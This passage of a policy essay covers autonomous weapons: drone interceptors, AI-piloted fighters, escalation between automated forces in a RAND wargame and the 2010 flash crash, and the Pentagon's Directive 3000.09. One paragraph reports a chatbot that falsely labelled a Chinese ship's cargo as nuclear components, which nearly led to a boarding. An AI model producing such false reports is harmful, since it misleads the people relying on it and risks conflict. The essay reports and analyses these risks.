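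Gun crews also have little time to react. A soldier told the Kyiv Independent that his team has "five or six seconds" to find, target and destroy a low-flying drone. Katola (2026) reports in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production* that faster drones can cut the time mobile gun crews have to react from about a minute to as little as six seconds.

The operator has much more time if he decides when the target first appears on radar. At 20 kilometres, with the gap closing at 236 metres per second, he has 85 seconds, but he sees only a moving marker, not an aircraft. A designer could require his consent then and let him veto the attack when the camera picture arrives. The veto would be useless against the fastest targets. It also needs a working link, and Euromaidan Press reports that Russian manufacturers have started fitting jammers to their attack drones to defeat interceptors.

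### AI pilots and uncrewed fighters

Unlike a Shahed drone chased by an interceptor, a fighter jet shoots back. Militaries have been testing for several years whether software can fly a fighter jet in combat against another.

In August 2020, DARPA held its AlphaDogfight Trials, in which programs from eight teams flew simulated F-16s against one another. The winning program, from a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator. It fired its simulated gun without human input. But it received its opponent's exact position, which no real sensor provides so reliably, and it made head-on gun attacks that safety rules forbid in training. Each fight involved only two aircraft, and neither used missiles.

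DARPA and the Air Force then put such software into a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16. In September 2023 it flew dogfights against a crewed F-16 in California, and the two came within about 600 metres of each other. DARPA did not announce who won. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could take over at any time, though DARPA said they did not need to during the dogfights. Neither aircraft fired a weapon, so no one had to authorise a shot.

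Two uncrewed jets shot down real targets in late 2025. In November, the Turkish Kizilelma destroyed a jet-powered target drone with a radar-guided missile. Its manufacturer, Baykar, celebrated the hit but did not make clear who gave the order to fire. It was probably an operator at the Kizilelma's ground control station.

Australia's Boeing-built MQ-28 Ghost Bat destroyed a target drone with an American AIM-120 missile in December. Boeing said that a crewed fighter supplied targeting data and that the MQ-28 received authorisation from a crewed E-7A radar aircraft. Both targets were drones built only to be shot at, and neither fought back.

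The US Air Force is developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. In July 2026 Anduril's YFQ-44A became the first CCA to fire a missile. The launch tested the release of the missile, an inert AIM-120 aimed at a "digital target" that existed only as data (Stassis, *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*, 2026). Software found the target, locked on and calculated an intercept course, and a supervisor on the ground gave the order to fire (New Atlas, *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch*, 2026).

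In November, General Atomics' YFQ-42A fired an AIM-120 from an internal weapons bay, also at a digital target (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*). The Air Force has ordered both aircraft into production and wants at least 500 of this first generation by 2032 (Rogoway, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*).

The official account of the July test, DVIDS's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026), says that these aircraft "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that a human operator will decide on every release and keep control of the aircraft at all times. But it also quotes General Dale White, who oversees the Pentagon's major weapons programmes, as saying that CCAs can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

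Both statements can be true if a person approves a particular target and the software then handles aiming and release. But if the pilot's "parameters" were only an area and a type of target, the aircraft would be choosing what to attack, which would make it an autonomous weapon system regardless of what the Air Force called it. A test with a single known target can't show which arrangement the Air Force intends.

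Jamming also makes it hard to keep the promise of control at all times. A CCA that loses its link could keep flying and even evade an attacker, but it would have to stop firing. New Atlas writes, without citing a source, that US combat protocol forbids autonomous weapon release. However, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons contains no such general ban.

None of these tests required an aircraft to pick out an enemy among friendly or civilian aircraft.

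### A toy duel

A simple model shows why a military might want to drop the approval step anyway. Suppose two armed robots meet. Each can fire once a second, and each shot has a 50% chance of destroying the other robot. One fires on its own and takes its first shot after 0.2 seconds. The other waits for a person's approval and takes its first shot after 2 seconds.

The first machine fires at 0.2 seconds and again at 1.2 seconds, before the second has fired at all. The second machine survives both shots with a probability of:

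0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

So it gets to fire only 25% of the time. When it does, it shoots next, and the two then take turns. Let p be its chance of winning from that point. It wins at once half of the time. Otherwise the enemy has a turn and misses half of the time, which puts the second machine back where it was:

p = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × p, so p = 2/3

Overall, the side that waits for approval wins 0.25 × 2/3, or about 17% of duels, and the other side wins 83%.

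If both machines fire on their own, or both wait 2 seconds, they shoot at the same moments. Each side then wins a third of the duels, and both machines are destroyed in the remaining third. The table gives one side's chance of winning for each combination.

| | Enemy waits for approval | Enemy fires on its own |
|---|---|---|
| We wait for approval | 33% | 17% |
| We fire on our own | 83% | 33% |

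Firing without approval improves a side's odds whatever the enemy does. But if both sides do it, each has the same 33% odds as if both had waited, and no person is checking the shots. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The two sides could agree to wait, but each would have reason to doubt the other, since nobody can tell from outside whether a person approved a shot.

The numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If each shot has only a 10% chance of hitting, the side that waits survives the first two shots 81% of the time. The delay also matters less at long range. Two fighters closing at a combined 600 metres per second cover about 1.1 kilometres in the 1.8 seconds between the first shots. A side whose radar identifies the enemy 2 kilometres sooner can wait for approval and still fire first. Waiting for a person's approval is therefore a serious handicap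 in a close-range gun duel, but much less of one when fighters exchange missiles over 50 kilometres.

The model also assumes that the other machine really is an enemy machine.

### When the target is only a machine

John Canning, an engineer at a US Navy weapons laboratory, proposed in 2006 that machines should target other machines, while humans decide whether to target people. Defences such as Phalanx and C-RAM already do something similar when they fire at incoming missiles and shells. In its simplest and broadest form, the argument is that machines should be free to attack other machines, because the rules that separate combatants from civilians exist to protect people, and a drone has no life to lose. Waiting for a human decision may also kill people if, for example, a Shahed drone is heading for a block of flats.

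The argument is strong in that case, but it depends on the weapon being able to distinguish an uncrewed machine from a crewed aircraft. Sensors measure properties such as size, shape, speed and heat, none of which directly shows whether someone is inside. The X-62A looks much like any other two-seat F-16, and it had people aboard while software was flying it. A rule that lets machines attack machines freely would have permitted both Patriot shootdowns of 2003, because the software misclassified the crewed jets as missiles.

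Interceptors also fly in the same airspace as crewed aircraft. UA.News reports that Ukraine's General Staff lists fighter aircraft and army aviation among the forces that hunt drones. Bower and Martire call identifying friendly forces a difficult challenge even when a human pilot is watching through the interceptor's camera.

Falling wreckage is another danger, because a disabled drone's warhead may still explode. By the formula for a falling bomb, a jet drone that an interceptor disables at 2,000 metres takes about 20 seconds to reach the ground. If it was flying at 500 kilometres per hour, it could land up to 2.8 kilometres further on, though air resistance would shorten that distance.

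The defenders' own weapons also fall. ABC News reported that after one attack near Kyiv, officials attributed an explosion to a Russian drone, while witnesses attributed it to a Ukrainian air-defence rocket. An interceptor that finds no target may also fly home over friendly troops with a primed explosive. Letting a Shahed through is usually worse, because it explodes where the enemy intended. But a few seconds' difference in when the interceptor strikes can determine whether the wreck lands in a field or a street.

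On the ground, people are often close to robots because soldiers load them, repair them and walk behind them. Ukrainian robots also evacuate the wounded, whom the law of war protects. A weapon allowed to attack any enemy robot could fire at one carrying a wounded soldier.

Destroying a robot can lead to attacks on people even if nobody is near it. This almost happened in June 2019, after Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. The United States planned to strike Iran in response, but President Trump called off the strikes.

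### Limits on place, time and target type

People who favour machine-on-machine attack can reply that limits on the weapons would address these dangers without requiring a person to approve every shot. A commander could let interceptors attack by themselves only over farmland, only during the hour of a raid, and only against objects that match the size, speed and altitude of a Shahed. The commander could also keep friendly aircraft out of the area until the hour is over. The Pentagon accepts some of this reasoning, since it exempts from its special review certain supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles.

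Conditions in Ukraine suit such limits fairly well. The country closed its airspace to civilian flights in 2022, so an interceptor is unlikely to meet an airliner. ABC News reports that Ukrainian air defences use jamming and AI to steer incoming drones into narrow corridors, where interceptors have a better chance of catching them. If those corridors run over empty land, falling wreckage is also less likely to hurt anyone. Interceptors may still destroy some friendly drones by mistake, but when each costs a few thousand dollars, a commander can accept more errors than with crewed aircraft.

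Limits on the type of target are harder to maintain. No sensor directly detects whether an aircraft is uncrewed, so the software has to infer it from features such as shape. A triangular wing only a few metres across is a good sign, because hardly any crewed aircraft looks like that. But The Straits Times reports that some of Russia's jet drones now have tubular bodies and short wings, more like cruise missiles. Each time the enemy changes the design, the defender must either widen the criteria or let the new drones through. Wider criteria may also fit a crewed aircraft, as the Patriot's criteria fitted the Tornado. Someone therefore has to check each new set of criteria against the crewed aircraft in the area, but has hours or days to do it rather than seconds.

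Limits on where machines may fire are harder to set in peacetime, when airliners and private planes use the same sky. In November 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial of their requests to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). His memo concerns approval by officials, not autonomous firing. But if a military records the risks of waiting more carefully than the risks of a wrong shot, its commanders have a reason to set the limits too wide.

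For ground robots, a commander could restrict attacks to robots that are firing, which would spare most robots carrying casualties. Uncrewed fighters are the hardest case. The main way to protect pilots from a machine that attacks other aircraft on its own is to keep crewed aircraft out of the area, but the US Air Force is buying uncrewed Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs) to fly beside crewed aircraft.

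## Automated forces that react to each other

A commander can limit where, when and at what his own machines fire, but he can't limit the enemy's machines and usually doesn't know what limits the enemy has set. When two automated forces meet, each reacts to what the other does, so even a commander who understands his own system perfectly may not be able to predict the result.

### Two cautious rules

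Suppose two countries, Blue and Red, patrol a disputed strait with armed drones. Blue's software keeps 20% more drones in the air than it detects on Red's side, and Red's software matches Blue's number. Each side starts with 10.

Blue's engineers test their system against a fixed group of 10 Red drones. It raises Blue's number to 12 and stops. Red's engineers test theirs against 12 Blue drones, and it also goes to 12 and stops. Each system is predictable and looks cautious. But over the strait, Red's 12 drones cause Blue to send more, which causes Red to send more. After n rounds:

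drones on each side = 10 × (1.2 × 1)ⁿ

After 10 rounds each side has about 62 drones in the air, a number neither government chose. The numbers grow because the product of the two responses, 1.2 × 1, is greater than 1. If Red kept only 80% as many drones as Blue, the product would be 0.96 and the numbers would slowly shrink, even with Blue's software unchanged. Blue's engineers can't tell which will happen unless they know Red's rule.

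Every count here is current and correct, unlike the late reports that can lead an operator to make a single drone swing further and further off its line. Speed determines whether people can step in. The governments have 10 days to notice the build-up if each round takes a day, but only 10 seconds if each round takes a second.

Rules for firing can combine in the same way. Suppose a Red battery switches on its targeting radar when an aircraft comes within 20 kilometres. Blue's drones fly towards any new radar to identify it, and they fire if the radar locks on to them. A Blue drone that strays to 19 kilometres could start a fight, even though both sides wrote only rules for responding.

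*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that even well-tested individual systems could produce catastrophic outcomes when militaries deploy them together. More testing by each military on its own would not remove this danger because, as Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer pointed out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), opponents will not test their systems against each other in advance.

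### RAND's wargame

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, tried out such a confrontation with human players and published the results in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and eight colleagues. In the scenario, China was the dominant power in East Asia, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. All four countries had AI and autonomous systems. Wong explains in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that her team wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed could make a conflict escalate at machine speed.

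Players could choose how autonomously their systems operated. China left many decisions to AI but had crews on many of its ships and submarines, while the United States and Japan kept people in charge of decisions and relied more on uncrewed machines.

The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research and grant-making body, recounts the events. China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States responded with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, China's central AI decision-support system. The attack had little effect because the carrier was not very modern. Japan and the United States then held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. They set their ships' missile defences to full autonomy, and China only watched the exercise.

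Next, China's AI sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. This puzzled the Americans, who saw no point in it. When the blockade failed, China began unrestricted submarine operations to keep Japanese civilian ships in port, and an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship was sunk. Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft. The allies considered this unacceptable and sank a crewed Chinese submarine.

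Those were the first deaths. "It was a different game after that," Wong recalled. China fired missiles at the American and Japanese fleets around the islands, causing damage and casualties. The fleets withdrew out of range, and China declared victory. The American players said they would have considered attacking China's carriers if the game had continued.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation, but the sequence of events gives this only limited support. The Americans had time to be puzzled by the blockade, and the allies made a decision before sinking the submarine. Two other causes are easier to see. The Americans could not work out the objective of China's AI, and China may have considered attacks on an uncrewed cargo ship and uncrewed aircraft to be low-risk. Automation can therefore cause a conflict to escalate even when people have time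 to think between steps.

RAND also compared different mixes of people and machines. It considered escalation least likely when people make the decisions and machines are in the line of fire, as on the American and Japanese side, and most likely when those roles are reversed, as on China's side. But the safer mix had a drawback in the game, because it left the allies reacting while China chose when to escalate.

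### How much one game can show

A wargame can help planners by revealing a possible chain of events that its designers had not thought of, even if those events happen only once. Wong's team had speculated that robots might destroy each other without anyone caring, and in the game they saw how such a fight could plausibly spread to people.

The game doesn't show how likely this chain of events is. Different players might have ignored the loss of the aircraft or left the submarine alone. The machines weren't real, so their behaviour depended on what the designers and players assumed about future AI. Researchers would have to run the game many times, with and without automation, to find out whether automation caused the escalation.

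Some later games come closer to this. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games that the centre ran in early 2023 as a randomised trial, with players who had at least 10 years of national security experience. The researchers randomly varied how much players knew about a rival's use of AI, so they could separate the effect of that knowledge from differences between the players, which a single game can't do.

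Repeating wargames more often would not fix every weakness in them. In *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan*, Heath (2023) warns against using games designed to simulate combat to answer political questions, such as how to control escalation. League and Dawson (2026) report in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From* that they expected escalation, but two nuclear-armed states with AI players got through a border crisis without going to war. People can therefore overestimate or underestimate how likely machines are to escalate.

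### The crash of 6 May 2010

Automated systems in the stock market have reacted to each other faster than people could follow. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Staff of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, investigated. Their final report came out that September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

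The regulators traced the crash to one large sale on a day when the market was already falling. A trader wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, and left the job to a program. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

Trading volume is a poor guide to how many people want to buy. If 50,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program sells 4,500 in the next. If other machines then pass the same contracts back and forth and volume doubles, the program sells 9,000, even though no new buyer has appeared. The rule might work well in a calm market but make a panic worse.

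Fast trading programs passed contracts back and forth, which investigators called a "hot potato" effect. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the official findings that in the 14 seconds up to 2:45:27 p.m., these programs traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all trading, but increased their holdings by only about 200. The fall also spread from futures to shares, because traders who profit from price gaps between the two bought the cheap futures and sold shares.

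By then the E-mini had lost more than 5% in four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28 the exchange's Stop Logic software paused trading in it for five seconds, according to the passages of the report in Mother Jones (2010). In SEC slides from that May, the rebound starts with this pause. The timing makes it likely that the pause helped, though we can't know what would have happened without it.

The machines caused only part of the problem. While the program was selling, long-term sellers sold over 80,000 contracts net, and long-term buyers bought only about 50,000. Fast trading made that shortage of buyers worse, much as automated forces might worsen a crisis that people had already started.

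### Why an enemy can't call a five-second halt

The exchange could stop the crash because every trader's orders went through its computers, so it could halt all buyers and sellers at once. Regulators later extended the idea with rules that halt trading in a share on all US exchanges for five minutes if its price swings 10% within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

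No authority can halt two enemies' weapons the way an exchange can halt trading. If one side's drones stop firing while the enemy's continue, that side loses its drones. A trading firm that stops alone may miss a profit, but its rivals can't use the pause to destroy it. An exchange can also cancel a trade afterwards, but nobody can undo a missile strike on a ship.

A pause also does less to calm a war than a market. Investors who thought shares were worth more than the panic price had a reason to buy once trading resumed, but after a submarine sinks with its crew, both governments have more reason to fight than before.

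The comparison exaggerates the danger in one respect, though. Computers can trade 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds, but weapons have to travel and ammunition runs out. A drone flying at 50 metres per second takes about 33 minutes to cross 100 kilometres of water. At that distance, people have time to intervene after the first launch, provided they are told about it and the machines still respond to commands. They have only seconds if the forces are already within range of each other, or if the fight is between programs on computer networks, where no weapon has to cross a physical distance.

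### The case for expecting rapid escalation

Scharre and others fear that automated forces could start or widen a war before leaders understand what is happening. People often call this a "flash war", after the flash crash. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (2019), which he wrote with Michael Horowitz and Alexander Velez-Green, argues that a country whose forces depend on human decisions may fear losing very quickly to one with autonomous weapons. If that country has nuclear weapons, it may threaten or use them earlier than it otherwise would, even if no machine malfunctions.

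Burgess Laird, who contributed to the wargame report, describes other ways autonomous weapons could start or escalate a conflict in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020). Like each of the two duelling robots, a government that expects a sudden attack has a reason to strike first. Machines may also misread attempts to de-escalate. If one side reduces its attacks to signal that it wants to talk, software programmed to exploit every opportunity may treat the lull as a good time to advance.

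Laird also imagines NATO using swarms around 2030 against Russian air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad. NATO might mean only to expel an invasion force from the Baltic states, but Russia's nuclear forces rely on some of the same kinds of radars and command networks, so Moscow could conclude that its nuclear weapons were the target. Automation is only part of this problem, since Laird notes that Russia already sees American precision weapons as a threat to its nuclear weapons.

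### Reasons for doubt

Commanders want weapons that do what they intend, so they may hold back a system that might start an unwanted battle, as the crew of the Vincennes did with its automatic Phalanx gun. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that psychology and organisational behaviour will shape nuclear risk more than the technology will. It adds that countries confident their nuclear forces would survive an attack have less reason to take dangerous risks with AI.

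The RAND players complicate this argument because they changed their systems' autonomy settings to signal resolve. Commanders value control, so giving some of it up can look like a credible threat. But an enemy can't see a software setting, so he may miss the signal and still face the added danger.

Losing a robot may also provoke less anger than losing a crew. President Trump called off strikes on Iran after it shot down an American drone in 2019. However, people may attack robots more readily for the same reason. As an invented example, suppose a crewed aircraft has a 10% chance of being attacked in a crisis, and such an attack leads to war 60% of the time. The risk of war is 6%. If a drone in its place has a 40% chance of being attacked, and an attack on it leads to war 20% of the time, the risk rises to 8%.

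There is no publicly known case of opposing automated weapons setting off a war, but there was a reported near miss involving a chatbot in spring 2026. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), published in a Chinese state newspaper, relays CNN's account of the incident. In that account, an American analyst used the chatbot to produce a report that wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear weapons components. Aircraft were already in the air to support a boarding when a closer review exposed the mistake. People had time to check the report, but they might not have if it had gone straight to an automated force.

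### Safeguards

One side can limit the build-up on its own. If Blue's software needs a person's approval to put more than 15 drones over the strait, the build-up stops at 15 on each side, because Red only matches Blue. The cap limits Blue's contribution even if Blue does not know Red's rule. But if Red's software sends 50% more drones than Blue, Blue's 15 drones will face 22 or 23 until somebody approves more.

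A military could apply the same principle to firing by letting machines shoot down incoming missiles while a person decides whether to attack the ship that launched them. RAND recommends running more wargames and assessing the escalation risk of new systems and ways of using them before militaries face each other with them in a crisis.

Other safeguards need the enemy's cooperation. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant to CNAS to study an "International Autonomous Incidents Agreement", which could set rules for how uncrewed ships and aircraft behave when they meet. The work is at an early stage. One workshop participant thought that people had spent more hours on the subject that day than on all earlier days combined.

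A hotline could help officials explain an accident before the other side retaliates. It would be too slow to stop an exchange that lasts seconds, but it might prevent the next one. The other side also has to believe the caller. A government that attacked deliberately could claim that its software had failed, and the other side might have no way to check.

### The US-China channel for AI incidents

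In September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States and China announced a channel to communicate about AI incidents. The White House text calls these "SI incidents", after Trump's preferred term "super intelligence", while the Chinese text uses "AI incidents". The passages quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) do not specify whether the channel covers military systems.

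The details of the channel were still undecided. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么* (2026) describes it as a concept and reports disagreement over who decides what counts as a serious threat to national security. Experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mostly expected it to handle events such as an AI agent breaking into computer systems or accidentally shutting down a hospital. One of them, Melanie Sisson of Brookings, said news of an incident affecting nuclear command should reach both leaders quickly.

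Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University had proposed stronger measures shortly before the summit. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Jiang wanted a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of meaningful human control. Sisson proposed that only humans be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems. BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation* reports that neither government had adopted the proposals, and that experts doubted the existing military channel would work well in a fast-moving crisis.

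The United States and China had already agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). That agreement does not cover conventional drones over a disputed strait, and the announced wording of the new channel does not oblige either government to call if a drone fires by mistake.

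## The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

Since 2012, the United States has unilaterally limited its own autonomous weapons through Directive 3000.09, an internal order that binds the whole Department of Defense, including the armed services. The directive is not a law, and the department can rewrite it. The latest public version, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), replaced *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), and neither version requires a human in the loop.

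### Who selects the target

The directive classes a weapon as autonomous if it selects targets itself and semi-autonomous if an operator selects them. A semi-autonomous weapon's software may still find and track possible targets, rank them, choose the moment to fire and steer the weapon to impact, as long as the operator keeps control over which targets the weapon attacks.

An operator may also select a "specific target group" instead of a single target. The 2012 version left that phrase undefined, so someone could have argued that an operator selects a group by telling a drone to attack any tank of a certain model. The 2023 version rules this out, because it counts a particular formation of tanks as a group but not a model of tank. The Harpy, whose operators choose only an area and some types of radar, is therefore autonomous by the American definition. The drones that Ukraine sent against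 Russian air bases in Operation Spiderweb are harder to classify. The aircraft at one base could count as a specific group, in which case a drone that lost its signal and picked one of them would still be semi-autonomous.

Homing weapons that look for their target only after launch count as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that only selected targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. The same weapon can therefore fall into either class depending on how its crew uses it. The Bat would probably have counted as semi-autonomous over open sea, but perhaps not in a harbour, where it tended to home on docks.

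People still disagree about what "autonomous weapon" means. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for updating the directive's definitions rather than replacing them.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The central rule in both versions is that designers must build these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Neither version defines "appropriate" or requires a person to approve each shot. Before the 2023 revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy. The rules and definitions of the 2023 version don't contain it either.

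The rule does not specify when people exercise their judgment. A commander who sends a weapon like the Harpy into an area for an hour has judged the area, the duration and the type of target, but not the individual radar it attacks. That amount of judgment may be enough over open sea but far too little near a hospital.

There is a good case for this flexibility. A rule that a person must approve every shot would forbid the automatic modes of Aegis and Phalanx in the emergencies they were built for. It would also guarantee little, as the C-RAM operator's role shows. Michael Horowitz, co-author of the nine-country experiment on automation bias, led the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 revision. According to CSIS, he called the directive's fundamental approach sound. He later told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that his team had drafted the current version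 to adapt to new technologies.

The drawback is that the department that wants the weapon also decides how much human judgment is appropriate. If officials approved a weapon that left people almost nothing to decide, they could call that level of judgment appropriate, and outsiders could not cite any wording in the directive against them. Human Rights Watch and other campaigners want a rule requiring meaningful human control instead. A Bloomberg report that NDTV republished in June 2026 describes the Pentagon's standard as far short of that.

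Britain's 2022 policy on AI in defence similarly calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. "Involvement" is if anything weaker than the Pentagon's "judgment", because a person can be involved in an attack without judging anything. Under either policy, the government decides case by case what the person has to do.

### Testing

The directive sets more exact requirements for design and testing. Testers must be confident enough that a weapon will work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must also finish its attacks within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator. The 2012 version of the directive limited the time but not the area.

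Operators need displays that clearly distinguish their own actions from the machine's, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The 2023 version also calls for technology and data sources that the relevant staff can audit and explain. This would help crews like the Patriot crew in Kuwait, who saw a missile symbol and had almost no basis for questioning it.

Both versions list jamming, spoofing and poor communications among the causes of failure, so designers have to plan for a lost link. The 2023 version adds that minimising failure means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission, not getting the risk as low as possible "by never engaging targets". A designer doesn't have to make a drone abort whenever it loses contact, even where that would be safest for bystanders.

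KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress. The office surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects about a 2021 memo on responsible AI. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the memo, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after deployment. The division that manages education on the guidelines had filled three of its 10 posts.

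This is only indirect evidence about the directive. The memo is guidance rather than a binding instruction, some of the projects were at an early stage, and not all of them were weapons. But the directive requires officials to check that a monitoring system is in place before they can field an autonomous weapon that needs special review, and the answers suggest that they shouldn't assume there is one.

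### Senior review and its exceptions

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again from three before they enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are among the three both times. The third is the under secretary for research at the first approval and the under secretary for acquisition at the second.

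They check the testing, the operator's controls and training, and the legal review. Before development, they must also verify that the design accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. This could matter a great deal for a drone interceptor, whose makers may have to widen its targeting criteria each time the enemy builds a new kind of drone.

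Some weapons skip the senior review, and these exceptions changed more between the two versions than the central rule did.

| Subject | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons | Exempt, but those on uncrewed platforms must not choose new targets after losing their link | Exempt if they have no autonomous mode |
| Supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed vehicles or bases with people | Exempt for local defence against sudden or massed attacks, but may not target humans | Exempt for the same purpose, against equipment only; the weapon may be somewhere else on the network |
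| Supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles | Senior review | Exempt, against equipment only |
| Non-lethal means, such as some electronic attacks, against equipment | Exempt | Exempt |
| Waiver for urgent need | Covers everything except the legal review | Covers the senior review, with no stated exception for the legal review |

An exemption removes only the senior review. The weapon still needs testing, legal review and ordinary approval, and the rule on human judgment still applies. The department must document why it considers a weapon exempt.

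The deputy secretary of defense grants the waiver. The missing exception for legal review is probably less alarming than it looks, because another part of the 2023 version separately requires the armed services to carry out legal reviews, and the waiver doesn't mention that part. In an urgent case, the three officials may not have to confirm that the legal review is finished, but the armed services still have to complete it.

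Horowitz told reporters that the 2023 revision was "not a major policy change", according to Inside Defense. Breaking Defense found no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons, just clearer wording, a flowchart and a working group to advise on reviews. Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, thought the revision seemed designed to make it easier to bring such weapons into the arsenal. The two readings are compatible, because a clearer process helps people get weapons approved and at least one new exemption frees some weapons from the senior review.

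### Weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles

Suppose the Navy wants to put a gun on an uncrewed boat to shoot down incoming drones, with an operator ashore who can stop it. The 2012 version exempted weapons defending a ship from the senior review only if the ship had people aboard, so this gun would have needed the review, but it no longer does under the 2023 version. The change makes some sense, because the gun does the same job as a Phalanx on a crewed ship, and uncrewed boats are of little use if anyone can destroy them cheaply.

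But the exemption for uncrewed vehicles is broader than this example. When a weapon defends a crewed ship, the directive exempts only local defence against sudden or massed attacks, a limit that doesn't apply to the defence of uncrewed vehicles. As worded, the exemption could cover a weapon that attacks a launcher because it threatens a drone, as well as one that shoots down the missile.

The targets must be equipment, or "materiel" in military language, but that can include equipment with people aboard, such as a crewed patrol boat. A weapon could therefore defend a robot by killing people, which goes further than John Canning's proposal to let machines target only other machines. RAND's wargame changed when the allies took this step and sank a crewed submarine. The exemption only removes the need for three senior officials to examine the weapon beforehand. The law of war and the commander's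 rules of engagement still apply, and they may well forbid the attack.

The exemption also covers only weapons with a human on the loop, whose designers must give operators the means to stop an attack before it causes unacceptable damage. For a gun on a remote boat, that means a radio or satellite link, which the enemy can jam. The 2023 version of the directive doesn't specify what the gun should do if the link is jammed. On a strict reading, the gun has to stop firing once nobody can intervene, which leaves the boat defenceless whenever the enemy jams it. On a looser reading, the designers have done enough if operators can stop an attack while the link is working. An updated directive could settle the question in one sentence.

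### The clause on lost communications

The 2012 version did have such a sentence, though for semi-autonomous weapons. It required designers to ensure that, in the event of "degraded or lost communications", such weapons on uncrewed platforms would not "autonomously select and engage" any target that an authorised human operator had not already selected.

This sentence was the clearest rule on lost links in either version of the directive. Under it, a drone that nobody could reach was allowed to attack only targets a person had already chosen. The 2023 version omits the sentence, and its policy rules contain no direct replacement.

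The deletion changes less than it appears to. The 2012 sentence was not a complete ban, because senior officials could still approve a weapon that did not comply with it. In the 2023 version, a semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from senior review only if it has no mode in which it is meant to work as an autonomous weapon. A drone that waits for an operator's choice while the link works, but picks its own targets when the link fails, has such a mode. Unless another exemption covers it, its makers need approval from the senior officials under either version.

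Even so, the directive is less clear without the 2012 sentence, which stated plainly what engineers had to build. They now have to work out the same result from the definitions and exemptions, which depend on what a weapon is "intended" to do. Suppose a drone loses its target in smoke after its link has failed, and its tracking software switches to a similar truck nearby. Nobody intended the drone to choose a new target, so its makers could still call it semi-autonomous. The general rules on failure apply to the drone, but they require acceptable risk, whereas the 2012 sentence prohibited a specific behavior.

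### Three drones out of contact

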